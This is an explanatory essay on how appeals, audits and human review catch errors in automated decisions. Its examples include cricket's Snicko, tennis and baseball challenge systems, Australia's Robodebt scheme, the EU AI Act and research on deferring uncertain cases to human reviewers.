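Carey was also involved in a review that failed because of bad evidence. On December 17, 2025, he had scored 72 runs for Australia against England in Adelaide when England's wicketkeeper caught a ball that his team thought had touched Carey's bat. The umpire ruled Carey not out, and England asked for a review.

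The reviewer, Chris Gaffaney, used Snicko, a system that matches sound from microphones in the stumps with video of the ball. Snicko showed a large spike, but it came before the ball reached the bat, so Gaffaney upheld the decision. Carey scored another 34 runs and said afterwards that he thought he had touched the ball.

Sky Sports' *Snicko operator admits mistake led to incorrect Alex Carey not out decision* reports that BBG Sports, which owns Snicko, concluded that its operator must have chosen the microphone at the wrong end of the pitch, which would have put the sound and pictures out of sync. BBG Sports took full responsibility. England got the review back before the next day's play, but the not out decision stood.

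The former England captain Michael Atherton thought Gaffaney had made the only decision he could, because he had to be certain before he overturned the umpire. A strict standard usually limits the damage a poor reviewer can do, but here it left the original mistake in place. It also gave Gaffaney no reason to ask why a loud noise had no apparent source. Evidence that makes no sense may mean the equipment is faulty, and a reviewer needs some way to check that before ruling.

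Todd Greenberg, the head of Cricket Australia, said the purpose of technology was to "take away the clanger or the howler", according to RNZ's *'Snicko' technology under fire again in Ashes test* (2025). He identified two human errors, the umpire's and the failure of the safeguard that should have caught it. The next day Gaffaney gave England's Jamie Smith out after Snicko showed a spike, although the video did not clearly show the ball touching the bat. By then players on both sides were openly unhappy with the system.

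### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

In welfare and credit, the reviewer is more often a person checking a computer's work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two opposite ways this check can go wrong. With automation bias, people defer too much and miss errors they have the information to detect. With algorithm aversion, they discount a program's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even if it remains more accurate than they are.

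Studies of criminal justice have found signs of both. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They may have already agreed with most of the advice, or ignored good and bad advice alike, so the low figure does not show that they were good at spotting bad advice.

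Green and Chen (2019) gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Man and machine*, the score made participants more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead reports that the score did not improve accuracy and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in people's decisions. On either account, giving a person the final decision did not reliably correct the algorithm.

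Real judges seem less deferential. Several studies in *Man and machine* found that judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations. But overriding them helps only if judges do it in the right cases. In a 2024 study of sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the recommendation. Race is not a legitimate consideration in sentencing, though some of the others may be.

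A 2025 study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely than other judges to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Adding this information to a statistical model improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. The better judges therefore seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm did not, which is one condition for a useful review.

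Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part, so the investigators had let many bad findings through.

Most of this research concerns people who see a recommendation before they decide, not people who hear an appeal afterwards. An appellant can point to the exact error, which should make it easier for the reviewer to find. Judging by Equifax's records, this is not always enough, because its staff usually accepted the data supplier's answer even when the consumer's documents contradicted it.

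Even without knowing the right answer to each case, an agency can test whether its reviewers defer to the computer. It could give similar reviewers the same file with different computer recommendations and compare their decisions. If most reviewers approve the file with one recommendation but most reject it with another, they are relying on the recommendation more than on the evidence. The test would not show which decision was correct.

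### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, examined 41 of these policies and found two problems. People cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. And because the policies assume they can, a government can use a poor algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the caseworker may get the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

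Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the agency's proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

One could object that the evidence for human failure comes from unrealistic settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight is largely theory and controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks. A volunteer who predicts a stranger's behaviour for a small payment may be less careful than an official who must answer for the result. But the official may have many other files waiting, so realistic conditions could make oversight worse.

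Others think better design can reduce the weakness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that oversight usually falls to subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures, and looks for ways the software's interface could help them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an organisation has to get its own structure right before it turns to the interface. Neither point refutes Green, who asks for evidence that a particular arrangement works before an agency relies on it.

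His criticism is most convincing against officials who routinely approve a computer's recommendations. It is weaker against appeals, because the person affected may bring evidence the computer never had. An agency that cites its appeal process as a safeguard should still have to show that its reviewers act on such evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Three of its articles matter most to someone contesting a decision:

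- Article 14 applies to the companies that develop these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.
- Article 26 applies to the organisations that use them, such as banks and benefits agencies. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.
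- Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles gives her a right to a fresh decision. She would have to rely on other law for that, such as the GDPR's right to contest some fully automated decisions. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reverse an output, but an overseer who never reverses one may still satisfy it.

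The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, including those for credit assessment. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The postponed requirements include Articles 14 and 26, so a bank's credit-scoring model has to meet them from December 2027.

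Article 86 was also due to apply from August 2, 2026. The delay does not obviously cover it, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems. But a lender could argue that nobody can use a right concerning high-risk systems until the rules that define them apply.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who doubts that human oversight works could also use that time to find out whether the people banks and agencies appoint catch errors.

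### Four tests of an independent reviewer

A reviewer can work in a separate office and still do little more than repeat the first decision. An agency can check four things.

First, the reviewer should be able to consider new evidence, including documents that the first decision-maker did not have, and to check the original records, not just the score or summary that a computer drew from them. Equifax's dispute process did not meet this requirement.

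The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the decision without permission from the people who made it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against naming a manager as responsible for a system that he does not understand and cannot change. Its example is Indian ration shops that used Aadhaar, the national identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible when a household went without food. The reviewer's authority must also cover the whole decision. In Bee's case, officials accepted that the car was not her husband's and then refused her for another reason.

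If TransUnion's workers had reviewed every item that consumers disputed in 2021, they would have had about 30 seconds for each one. Nobody can compare a bank's letter with a credit file in that time, so most reviewers would have had to accept the computer's result or the supplier's answer.

Finally, the reviewer should record a reason whether or not she changes the decision. Telangana required reasons only from officials who departed from the computer's prediction. The reason also has to be specific. If the credit bureaus had been required to say what they checked, Rebecca Sheppard could have seen whether anyone had read the loan company's confirmation.

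## What reversals change in later decisions

Even a good reviewer can correct only the decisions that people contest. Baseball's challenges correct about a fifth of wrong calls, and appeals against MiDAS's fraud findings could have corrected only about a tenth of those that were wrong. Appeals would do much more good if reversals, or the prospect of them, also reduced mistakes in the decisions nobody contests. Sport offers the clearest evidence on this, because cameras record the uncontested decisions too.

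### Tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye

Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's tennis matches from 2005 to 2008, when tournaments were introducing challenges. At seven of the 35 tournaments, Hawk-Eye tracked the ball but players could not yet challenge, so the researchers could compare umpires' calls with and without review. Where a challenge had changed a call, they used the umpire's original call.

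Once players could challenge, umpires called close balls "in" more often. Among balls that landed within 20 mm of the line on either side, the share called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. As a result, the error rate on balls up to 20 mm outside the line rose from about 25% to 33.5%, an increase of 34%.

An earlier version of the study reported that umpires made 8% fewer mistakes overall on balls within 100 mm of the line. The November 2026 version, retitled *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, still estimates a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the error rate, but this is too uncertain to rule out no change. The researchers also found no sign that umpires had become careless because a machine could catch their errors.

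The unadjusted figures show how umpires' own calls and players' challenges each affected the number of mistakes:

| Mistakes per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review, before challenges | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpire called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, umpire called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

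Challenges corrected about 28% of the mistakes umpires made under review. If review caused the whole difference between the first and last columns, about 70% of the improvement came from successful challenges and the other 30% from changes in umpires' first calls. The overall fall is uncertain enough that the second share could be zero.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Nearly all the matches without challenges took place earlier, and the researchers did not know which umpire made which call. The shift in mistakes from one side of the line to the other was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant when they compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods. The results also varied by type of shot, with umpires making more mistakes under review on serves within 20 mm of the line but probably fewer on other shots within 100 mm.

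### Why umpires let more rallies continue

An "out" call stops the rally, so if a player successfully challenges it, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, often in front of an angry player and a noisy crowd. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge ends the point as the correct call would have. An umpire who wants to avoid a public argument therefore has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

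Umpires' behaviour within matches partly supports this explanation. They called more of the later close balls in after a challenge reversed an "out" call, and fewer after a challenge reversed an "in" call. The response to a reversed "out" call was stronger, by about nine percentage points for each additional reversal. But when the researchers compared reversals with challenges that had upheld the same kind of call, the difference between the two responses was too uncertain to confirm.

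Umpires may also have learned from the replays that they had been too quick to call balls out. Without review, they wrongly called balls out more often than they wrongly called them in, but with review they made the two mistakes about equally often. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, although the study can't rule out less formal pressure.

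Another possibility is that umpires preferred the mistake that players were more likely to correct. Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who was unsure and wanted the right result could reasonably have called the ball in and left the players to challenge.

After challenges, the change in umpires' calls left about 0.4 more wrong "in" calls and 1.6 fewer wrong "out" calls uncorrected per 100 close balls. The change was therefore an improvement unless a wrong "in" call did more than four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call.

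Benefit claimants appeal only against decisions that hurt them, so an official who dislikes reversals can avoid them by granting more doubtful claims. Suppose this reduces wrong refusals in the invented agency from 4,000 to 3,500 but raises wrong grants from 1,000 to 1,700. Total errors rise from 5,000 to 5,200, while appeals fall. The change is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong grant, which is likely when the claimant depends on the money. But the agency couldn't make that judgement from its appeals record, which would show the fall in wrong refusals but not the rise in wrong grants.

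### Baseball umpires and the automated zone

The same question arose in baseball in 2026, when players could first challenge calls in the major leagues. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls that year with the trend from 2015 to 2025, using 4.1 million pitches. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated where a pitch was equally likely to be called a ball or a strike, a position that shifts if an umpire simply uses a smaller zone. They also measured how abruptly calls changed from balls to strikes around that position, which changes if an umpire judges location more precisely.

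Umpires' precision continued its years-long trend of improvement in 2026. But the zone they called shrank towards the automated one by more than the trend predicted, especially at the bottom and on the side farthest from the batter. Umpires therefore called far fewer strikes on pitches outside the automated zone, while their mistakes on pitches inside it followed no common pattern. The table gives error rates for three kinds of pitch that passed within three inches of an edge.

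| Pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–2025 | Same, 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–2025 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Pitches wrongly called strikes fell by between 33% and 50% across all six pitch types the researchers examined. The opposite error, wrongly calling a pitch a ball, rose significantly only for changeups, which are slower pitches thrown to look like fastballs. As in tennis, umpires reduced one kind of mistake partly by making more of another, but the reduction was much larger than the increase.

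Before 2026, umpires had generally called a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which helped those batters. This difference also narrowed. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls.

These changes don't show that challenges made umpires better. The league changed its definition of the zone in the same season, so umpires may have moved towards the rectangle because it was the new rule. Some of the earlier calls counted as mistakes may have been correct under the old definition. Challenges also began for every umpire at once, which left no comparison group.

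The effects of individual reversals give a better idea of what umpires learned from challenges. After a challenge turned a ball into a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at the edge nearest the pitch for the rest of the game. After a challenge turned a strike into a ball, he seemed to call a smaller zone there, but the evidence was weaker. Neither type of reversal clearly affected his calls at the other edges.

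By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers could no longer detect either adjustment. Their estimates were close to zero but imprecise, so they may have missed a small lasting effect. Umpires seem to have changed their zone for the season mainly because of the new rule or the general prospect of review, and much less because lessons from particular reversals added up.

An umpire whose call is reversed can adjust before the next pitch, but software keeps applying the same rule until someone changes it. A reversal improves the software's later decisions only if someone with the authority to change the program learns of the result and makes the change.

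### How Robodebt created its debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) explains that the scheme spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had told the benefits office each fortnight.

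As with MiDAS in Michigan, averaging could make someone who had worked for only part of the year appear to have earned money in fortnights when she had truthfully reported none. She then had to explain the difference. If she did not provide enough information, the government treated the averaged figure as proof that she owed money. It took repayments from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Over the life of the scheme, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

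In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned officials that averaging income might not comply with the law, which based benefits on people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, passed on to ministers the advice that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before.

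The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry. The government kept raising debts from averages alone for almost three more years.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an answer Shorten gave in Parliament as a minister, says the tribunal began questioning averaging in 2016. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued his first ruling against averaging. The later inquiry counted at least 424 tribunal cases of this kind.

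The appeal process worked for the people who brought those cases, because an independent reviewer checked whether the law allowed the computer's figure. But 424 cases amount to roughly one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, and the department kept using averaging for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

One reason is that few outsiders could learn of the rulings, because the tribunal heard welfare cases in two stages and did not publish its first-stage decisions. The department could have appealed to the second stage, where the tribunal published its reasons. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports the inquiry's finding that the department did not appeal against Carney's 2017 decisions. The department rejected his reasoning and kept averaging income.

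A first-stage ruling settled only the claimant's own debt, so the department could lose cases one at a time, leave other debts unchanged and avoid a wider argument. It had a reasonable argument for not abandoning a national scheme after one such ruling, since another tribunal member might have disagreed. But it could have asked a higher authority to settle the question. It could not reasonably reject the tribunal's view, decline to appeal and continue as if nobody had raised a serious doubt.

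Because the ruling was not published, other claimants could not benefit from it either, and each had to find the fault themselves. An applicant who knew that a tribunal had rejected averaging might have appealed instead of paying, and an adviser could have used the same argument for her clients.

The rulings did not reach some people in the department who needed them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, told the inquiry that she had never read the key 2017 ruling. She explained that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

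Thirteen thousand decisions is about 50 every working day, so Bundy's concern about the volume was reasonable, but she did not need to read them all. If the staff who handled each case had marked decisions that rejected a method used in many other cases, a manager could have seen within weeks that averaging was a recurring reason for defeat. The failure is particularly serious because Bundy was responsible for a stage of the same appeal process, and internal reviewers who do not know why the tribunal reverses decisions are likely to uphold the next one with the same fault.

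### The inquiry and the settlements

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, and a court case that year established that the practice was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor legal.

The inquiry also criticised the bodies that should have stopped the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's preface, which describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis and says that several checks, including the tribunal and the ombudsman who investigates complaints about government, had not hindered it.

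The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the welfare agency and the social services department identify tribunal cases with wider significance and bring them to senior officials' attention. It wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-stage welfare decisions. It also called for outside experts to have access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and for a body with the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

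These measures would have made Carney's rulings much harder to ignore. But none of the listed recommendations specifically requires an agency to find and reopen similar cases after a tribunal reverses one. A senior official who received the ruling could still correct that one debt and leave thousands of similar ones uncorrected.

Unlike the individual appeals, a class action eventually led to a settlement. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that the government settled in November 2020 without admitting liability. It paid about A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents provided grounds for alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

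Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the original settlement in 2024. The parties agreed on a new one, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Some of this will go to people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

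The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Under the court's timetable, the last people with individually assessed claims should receive their money by the end of July 2028, more than 11 years after Carney's first ruling.

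### From one reversal to a general correction

An agency can prevent this by treating a reversal as possible evidence of errors in other cases. Suppose it raises 20,000 debts in a year from averaged income, and 6,000 are wrong because the person worked for only part of the year. Appeals correct 240 of them. The other 5,760 remain, and the same program will create similar errors the following year. To correct the remaining debts, the agency has to take four steps.

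The reviewer first records why she changed the decision, not just that the appeal was allowed. She might have received a new medical report, noticed that a clerk had typed the wrong figure, found that a database had confused two people, or rejected the rule itself. The reason matters because a typing mistake probably affects one person, while a faulty database or rule almost certainly affects others. The agency should record the reason even when it concedes an appeal before a hearing, as Britain's DWP did in 19% of appeals against disability benefit decisions. Otherwise it could keep conceding cases with the same fault without anyone noticing the pattern.

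The agency then searches for similar cases. If the reviewer found that averaging was unlawful, the agency needs to examine all 20,000 debts, because even a debt of the right amount lacked a proper basis. If the reviewer found that averaging was lawful but inaccurate for people with irregular work, the agency could look for those who started or left a job during the year. Suppose this narrower search finds 7,000 people, including 5,500 of the 5,760 with uncorrected errors. The agency would review 13,000 fewer files but miss 260 people with errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong debt causes.

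How many reversals justify a search also depends on the cause. After one well-reasoned ruling that a rule is unlawful, the agency should either accept the ruling or promptly seek a higher one. One reversal over unreliable data may be a coincidence, but checking a small sample of similar files would show whether it was.

The agency must also repair the rule, and it should stop using the faulty one during the repair. If it reopened old debts first, the program would continue to create new errors. Before using the replacement, the agency can test it on cases that reviewers have already examined. The new rule should give the right answer in the 240 reversed cases and still reach the original decision in cases where reviewers found it correct.

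Finally, the agency reopens the old decisions without waiting for each person to ask. When people have to apply for compensation, many do not. In Michigan, fewer than half of the people eligible for the MiDAS settlement filed claims. In Australia, about 125,000 people registered for the second Robodebt settlement, compared with about 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. Some of those who did not apply may have suffered little further loss, but others may have moved, missed the notice or lost trust in the government.

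People may still owe money after their case is reopened. The Australian settlement distinguishes those who still owed something after officials recalculated their debts properly. For some, the new figure was lower than the amount the government had already taken, and for others it was the same or higher. The agency therefore needs to make a new decision based on sound evidence as well as reverse the old one.

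A search may also find errors in people's favour. The agency can correct future payments, but it should be reluctant to reclaim past overpayments from people who did nothing wrong. If one claimant's successful appeal could leave thousands of others with new debts, advisers would have a reason to discourage such appeals.

Michigan's review reversed roughly nine times as many fraud findings as had gone through the appeals process, which suggests that a general review can correct far more errors than individual appeals. But the agency began it only after claimants had sued. An agency that recorded the causes of its early reversals could start such a review much sooner.

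### Why reversals make poor training data

If a machine-learning model made the original decisions, an agency might try to correct it by expanding its training data with decisions that people reviewed and changed on appeal. These examples give a distorted picture of the model's errors, even though they are available at no extra cost.

The tennis figures show how large the distortion can be. When calls could be challenged, umpires wrongly called 6.2 of every 100 close balls in and 6.3 out, but challenges corrected 2.1 of the first kind of mistake and only 1.4 of the second. If a model were trained on the corrections alone, its data would contain about three wrong "in" calls for every two wrong "out" calls. It could learn to call more balls out, even though umpires made both mistakes about equally often.

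Lee and colleagues similarly warn that feedback from baseball challenges is sparse and may be unrepresentative, because the system rules publicly only on calls that a player suspected were wrong. An umpire who learned only from those calls would know little about the mistakes players could not see.

Benefits appeals distort the data further because every correction changes a refusal to a grant. A model trained only on these examples would grant more and more claims, and no example would show when it was granting too many.

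People who are wrongly refused also differ in how readily they appeal. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people who have help from an adviser and 1,000 who do not. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them, the agency has 160 corrections to learn from in the first group and 40 in the second, although the model wrongly refused the same number of people in each.

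The uncontested cases may do more damage than the missing corrections. If the agency assumes that every refusal it did not reverse was right, its training data will include 840 wrong refusals of people with advisers and 960 of people without, all labelled as correct. The new model will learn to repeat them. The people least able to appeal would therefore benefit least from the retraining.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for an uneven sample by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to enter it. In this example, each wrongly refused person with an adviser had a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of ending up among the corrections, and each person without one had a 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance. Dividing the number of corrections by these chances recovers the true totals:

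160 / 0.16 = 1,000 and 40 / 0.04 = 1,000

But for people without an adviser, the agency sees only the 40 corrections. It can't know that these were 4% of the wrong refusals in that group unless it has another way to count the remaining 960. No weighting can recover the wrongly granted claims, because their chance of a successful appeal is zero.

Retraining a model on appeal results also cannot make up for evidence that the model never receives. Suppose an agency refuses two claimants with identical records, and one wins her appeal with a letter from a specialist. If the agency adds her result to the training data without the letter, the data will contain the same facts with a grant in one case and a refusal in the other. The model may start granting claims to everyone with that record, including people whose doctors would not support them. Asking future claimants for a specialist's letter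 before deciding would be a more useful correction.

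## Checking the decisions nobody appeals

An agency has to check decisions itself to find errors that nobody appealed against. It can audit a random sample, or it can have the software estimate how uncertain each decision is and refer the most doubtful ones to a person. Both methods use reviewers who could otherwise be hearing appeals.

### What a random audit measures

The invented agency made 100,000 decisions and got 5,000 wrong, and its 480 appeals corrected 320 of those errors. Suppose it also draws 1,000 decisions at random and has auditors check each one against the original records. If the auditors recognise every error, they will find about 50. The audit takes about twice as many reviews as the appeals and corrects only about 1% of the errors.

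But the audit also gives the agency an estimate of its error rate, which the appeals could not. If a share p of a sample of n decisions is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 5% and n at 1,000, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. The agency can estimate that it made between 3,600 and 6,400 errors, and that appeals corrected between 5% and 9% of them. Halving the margin would take four times as many audits.

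About ten of the 50 errors would be benefits granted to people who did not qualify, which never appear in the appeals record. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and would be consistent with anything from about 500 to 1,800 wrong grants among the 100,000 decisions.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If 0.3% of decisions were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). The agency could reasonably rule out a much higher error rate, but it might still have made 300 wrong decisions in every 100,000.

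Some serious problems are so rare that a random check finds few cases. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. At that rate, a random check of 1,000 tweets would find about three hateful ones, and there is a one in 18 chance that it would find none.

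When the researchers looked for the same tweets five months later, they found 80% of the hateful ones still online. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Yet Twitter's last transparency report before the company's sale in 2022 presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. Both can be true, because a count of removals, like an overturn rate, leaves out everything the platform missed.

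Small groups need their own samples. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 decisions concern people with a rare illness, and a fifth of those decisions are wrong. An audit of 1,000 decisions would include about 20 from this group and find four errors, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 6% to 44%. Drawing 200 cases from the group would narrow the range to 14% to 26%. The agency would then have to give those cases less weight when it calculated its overall error rate, because they would be overrepresented in the sample. Tonneau and colleagues drew separate samples for each language for the same reason.

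An audit also depends on the auditors' accuracy, especially when errors are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, auditors who were right 90% of the time would flag 140, including 95 that were correct, and report an error rate of 14% instead of 5%. A second auditor should therefore check the files independently before the agency publishes the figure or changes anyone's benefit. Tonneau and colleagues used a similar check when they had three people label every tweet.

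### Referring the doubtful cases

Software can estimate its uncertainty in several ways. Many models produce a probability with each answer. Another method is to run a language model several times on the same question and count how often the answers agree.

*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested uncertainty measures on software that judges whether a text is favourable to a particular person or organisation. Errors were much more common among the least certain 10% of the software's answers than in the full set. The better measures ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one 70% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reviewer still has to correct the errors without changing answers that were right.

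Ranking can save reviewers a lot of work when errors are rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that the 3.2% of tweets that software scored as most likely to be hateful contained about half of all hateful tweets. A moderator reading those would find one hateful tweet in about 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

An agency deciding which cases to refer should consider the harm an error would do as well as its probability. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, H the harm if it stands, and c the cost of a review, including the delay it causes for other cases. If reviewers reliably correct the errors they see, a case is worth referring when:

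pH > c

If the number of reviews is fixed, the agency can rank cases by expected harm (pH) and work down the list until it reaches that number. A decision with a 10% chance of doing 5,000 worth of harm should come before one with a 40% chance of doing 1,000 worth, because the expected harm is 500 in the first case and 400 in the second.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how a queue changes this rule. Their experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. Experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. If they could review every case immediately, the system should refer any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. But a case joining an empty queue would wait an average of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 rounds, which adds 0.056 to the penalty for referring it. The threshold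 therefore rises to at least 31%, and it rises further as the queue grows. When experts were slow, methods that accounted for the queue generally incurred much lower penalties than methods that ignored it.

Their model assumes that experts are always right. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, 2026) instead simulated reviewers who improve briefly as they warm up and then tire. The simulated reviewers' accuracy on images of colon tissue peaked at 90–100% and could fall to 60–70% over a session of up to 100 images. A referral method that counted how many cases the reviewer had already seen was more accurate than methods that assumed constant performance, whatever share of the images went to the reviewer.

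The researchers programmed the fatigue themselves, so the result doesn't show how quickly real caseworkers tire. Their system also had to choose between a tired person and the software, whereas a benefits agency could often keep a difficult file until the next morning.

Good ranking cannot make up for too few reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets across six languages. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

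### Errors made with confidence

The main weakness of referral is that it misses errors the software makes with high confidence. A credit model using Elena's old salary might calculate that she was almost certain to fall below the bank's cut-off. The refusal could be wrong even if the calculation was sound, because the error was in the record. Similarly, MiDAS found fraud whenever someone missed the deadline for its questionnaire, and nothing in that rule would have marked the finding as doubtful.

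Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each question 20 times. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger model was right 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and the smaller one 68%. When fewer answers agreed, the level of agreement was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. It was much more informative on mathematics problems, so an agency can't assume that an uncertainty measure that works on one kind of case will work on another.

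Referral based on a poor measure may be no better than choosing cases at random. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested software that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. It decided some cases itself and sent the rest to a person:

| | Original version | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cases it decided itself | 85.9% | 96.8% |
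| Share of its errors sent to a person | 72.1% | 96.3% |
| Wrong decisions that escaped review, as a share of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% |

The original version caught 72% of the errors, but these figures imply that it did so by sending about 73% of cases to a person. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have worked equally well. The adjusted version was much better at choosing, but it left people to read about 84% of the cases. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, argues that the value of such software lies in identifying the cases it can safely decide, which on these figures were about one in six.

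Referral also produces misleading feedback. The agency learns whether a decision was right only if a person reviews it, so if the software wrongly treats a type of case as safe, the agency may never discover the error. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Saketos and colleagues found that a system relying on its average results so far could overestimate its accuracy on a type of answer and stop referring it, which cut off the evidence that would have corrected the estimate. Their method assumes the worst plausible accuracy for each type until people have reviewed enough cases.

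Random audits provide some of that missing evidence, because they include cases the software decided with high confidence. They can also reduce referrals. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied software that grades answers and refers those below a confidence threshold. When the researchers set the threshold using 384 checked examples instead of 96, the typical share of cases referred fell from 32% to 13%, and their measure of risk fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. The examples all came from the same pool of test questions, so referrals might fall less in an office where the cases change over time.

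### When an AI agent takes the actions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. If it deletes a customer's records, the customer probably won't find out until much later, when an appeal may be useless. Oversight therefore depends mostly on the person using the agent, who can approve actions in advance, interrupt the agent while it works or check the results afterwards.

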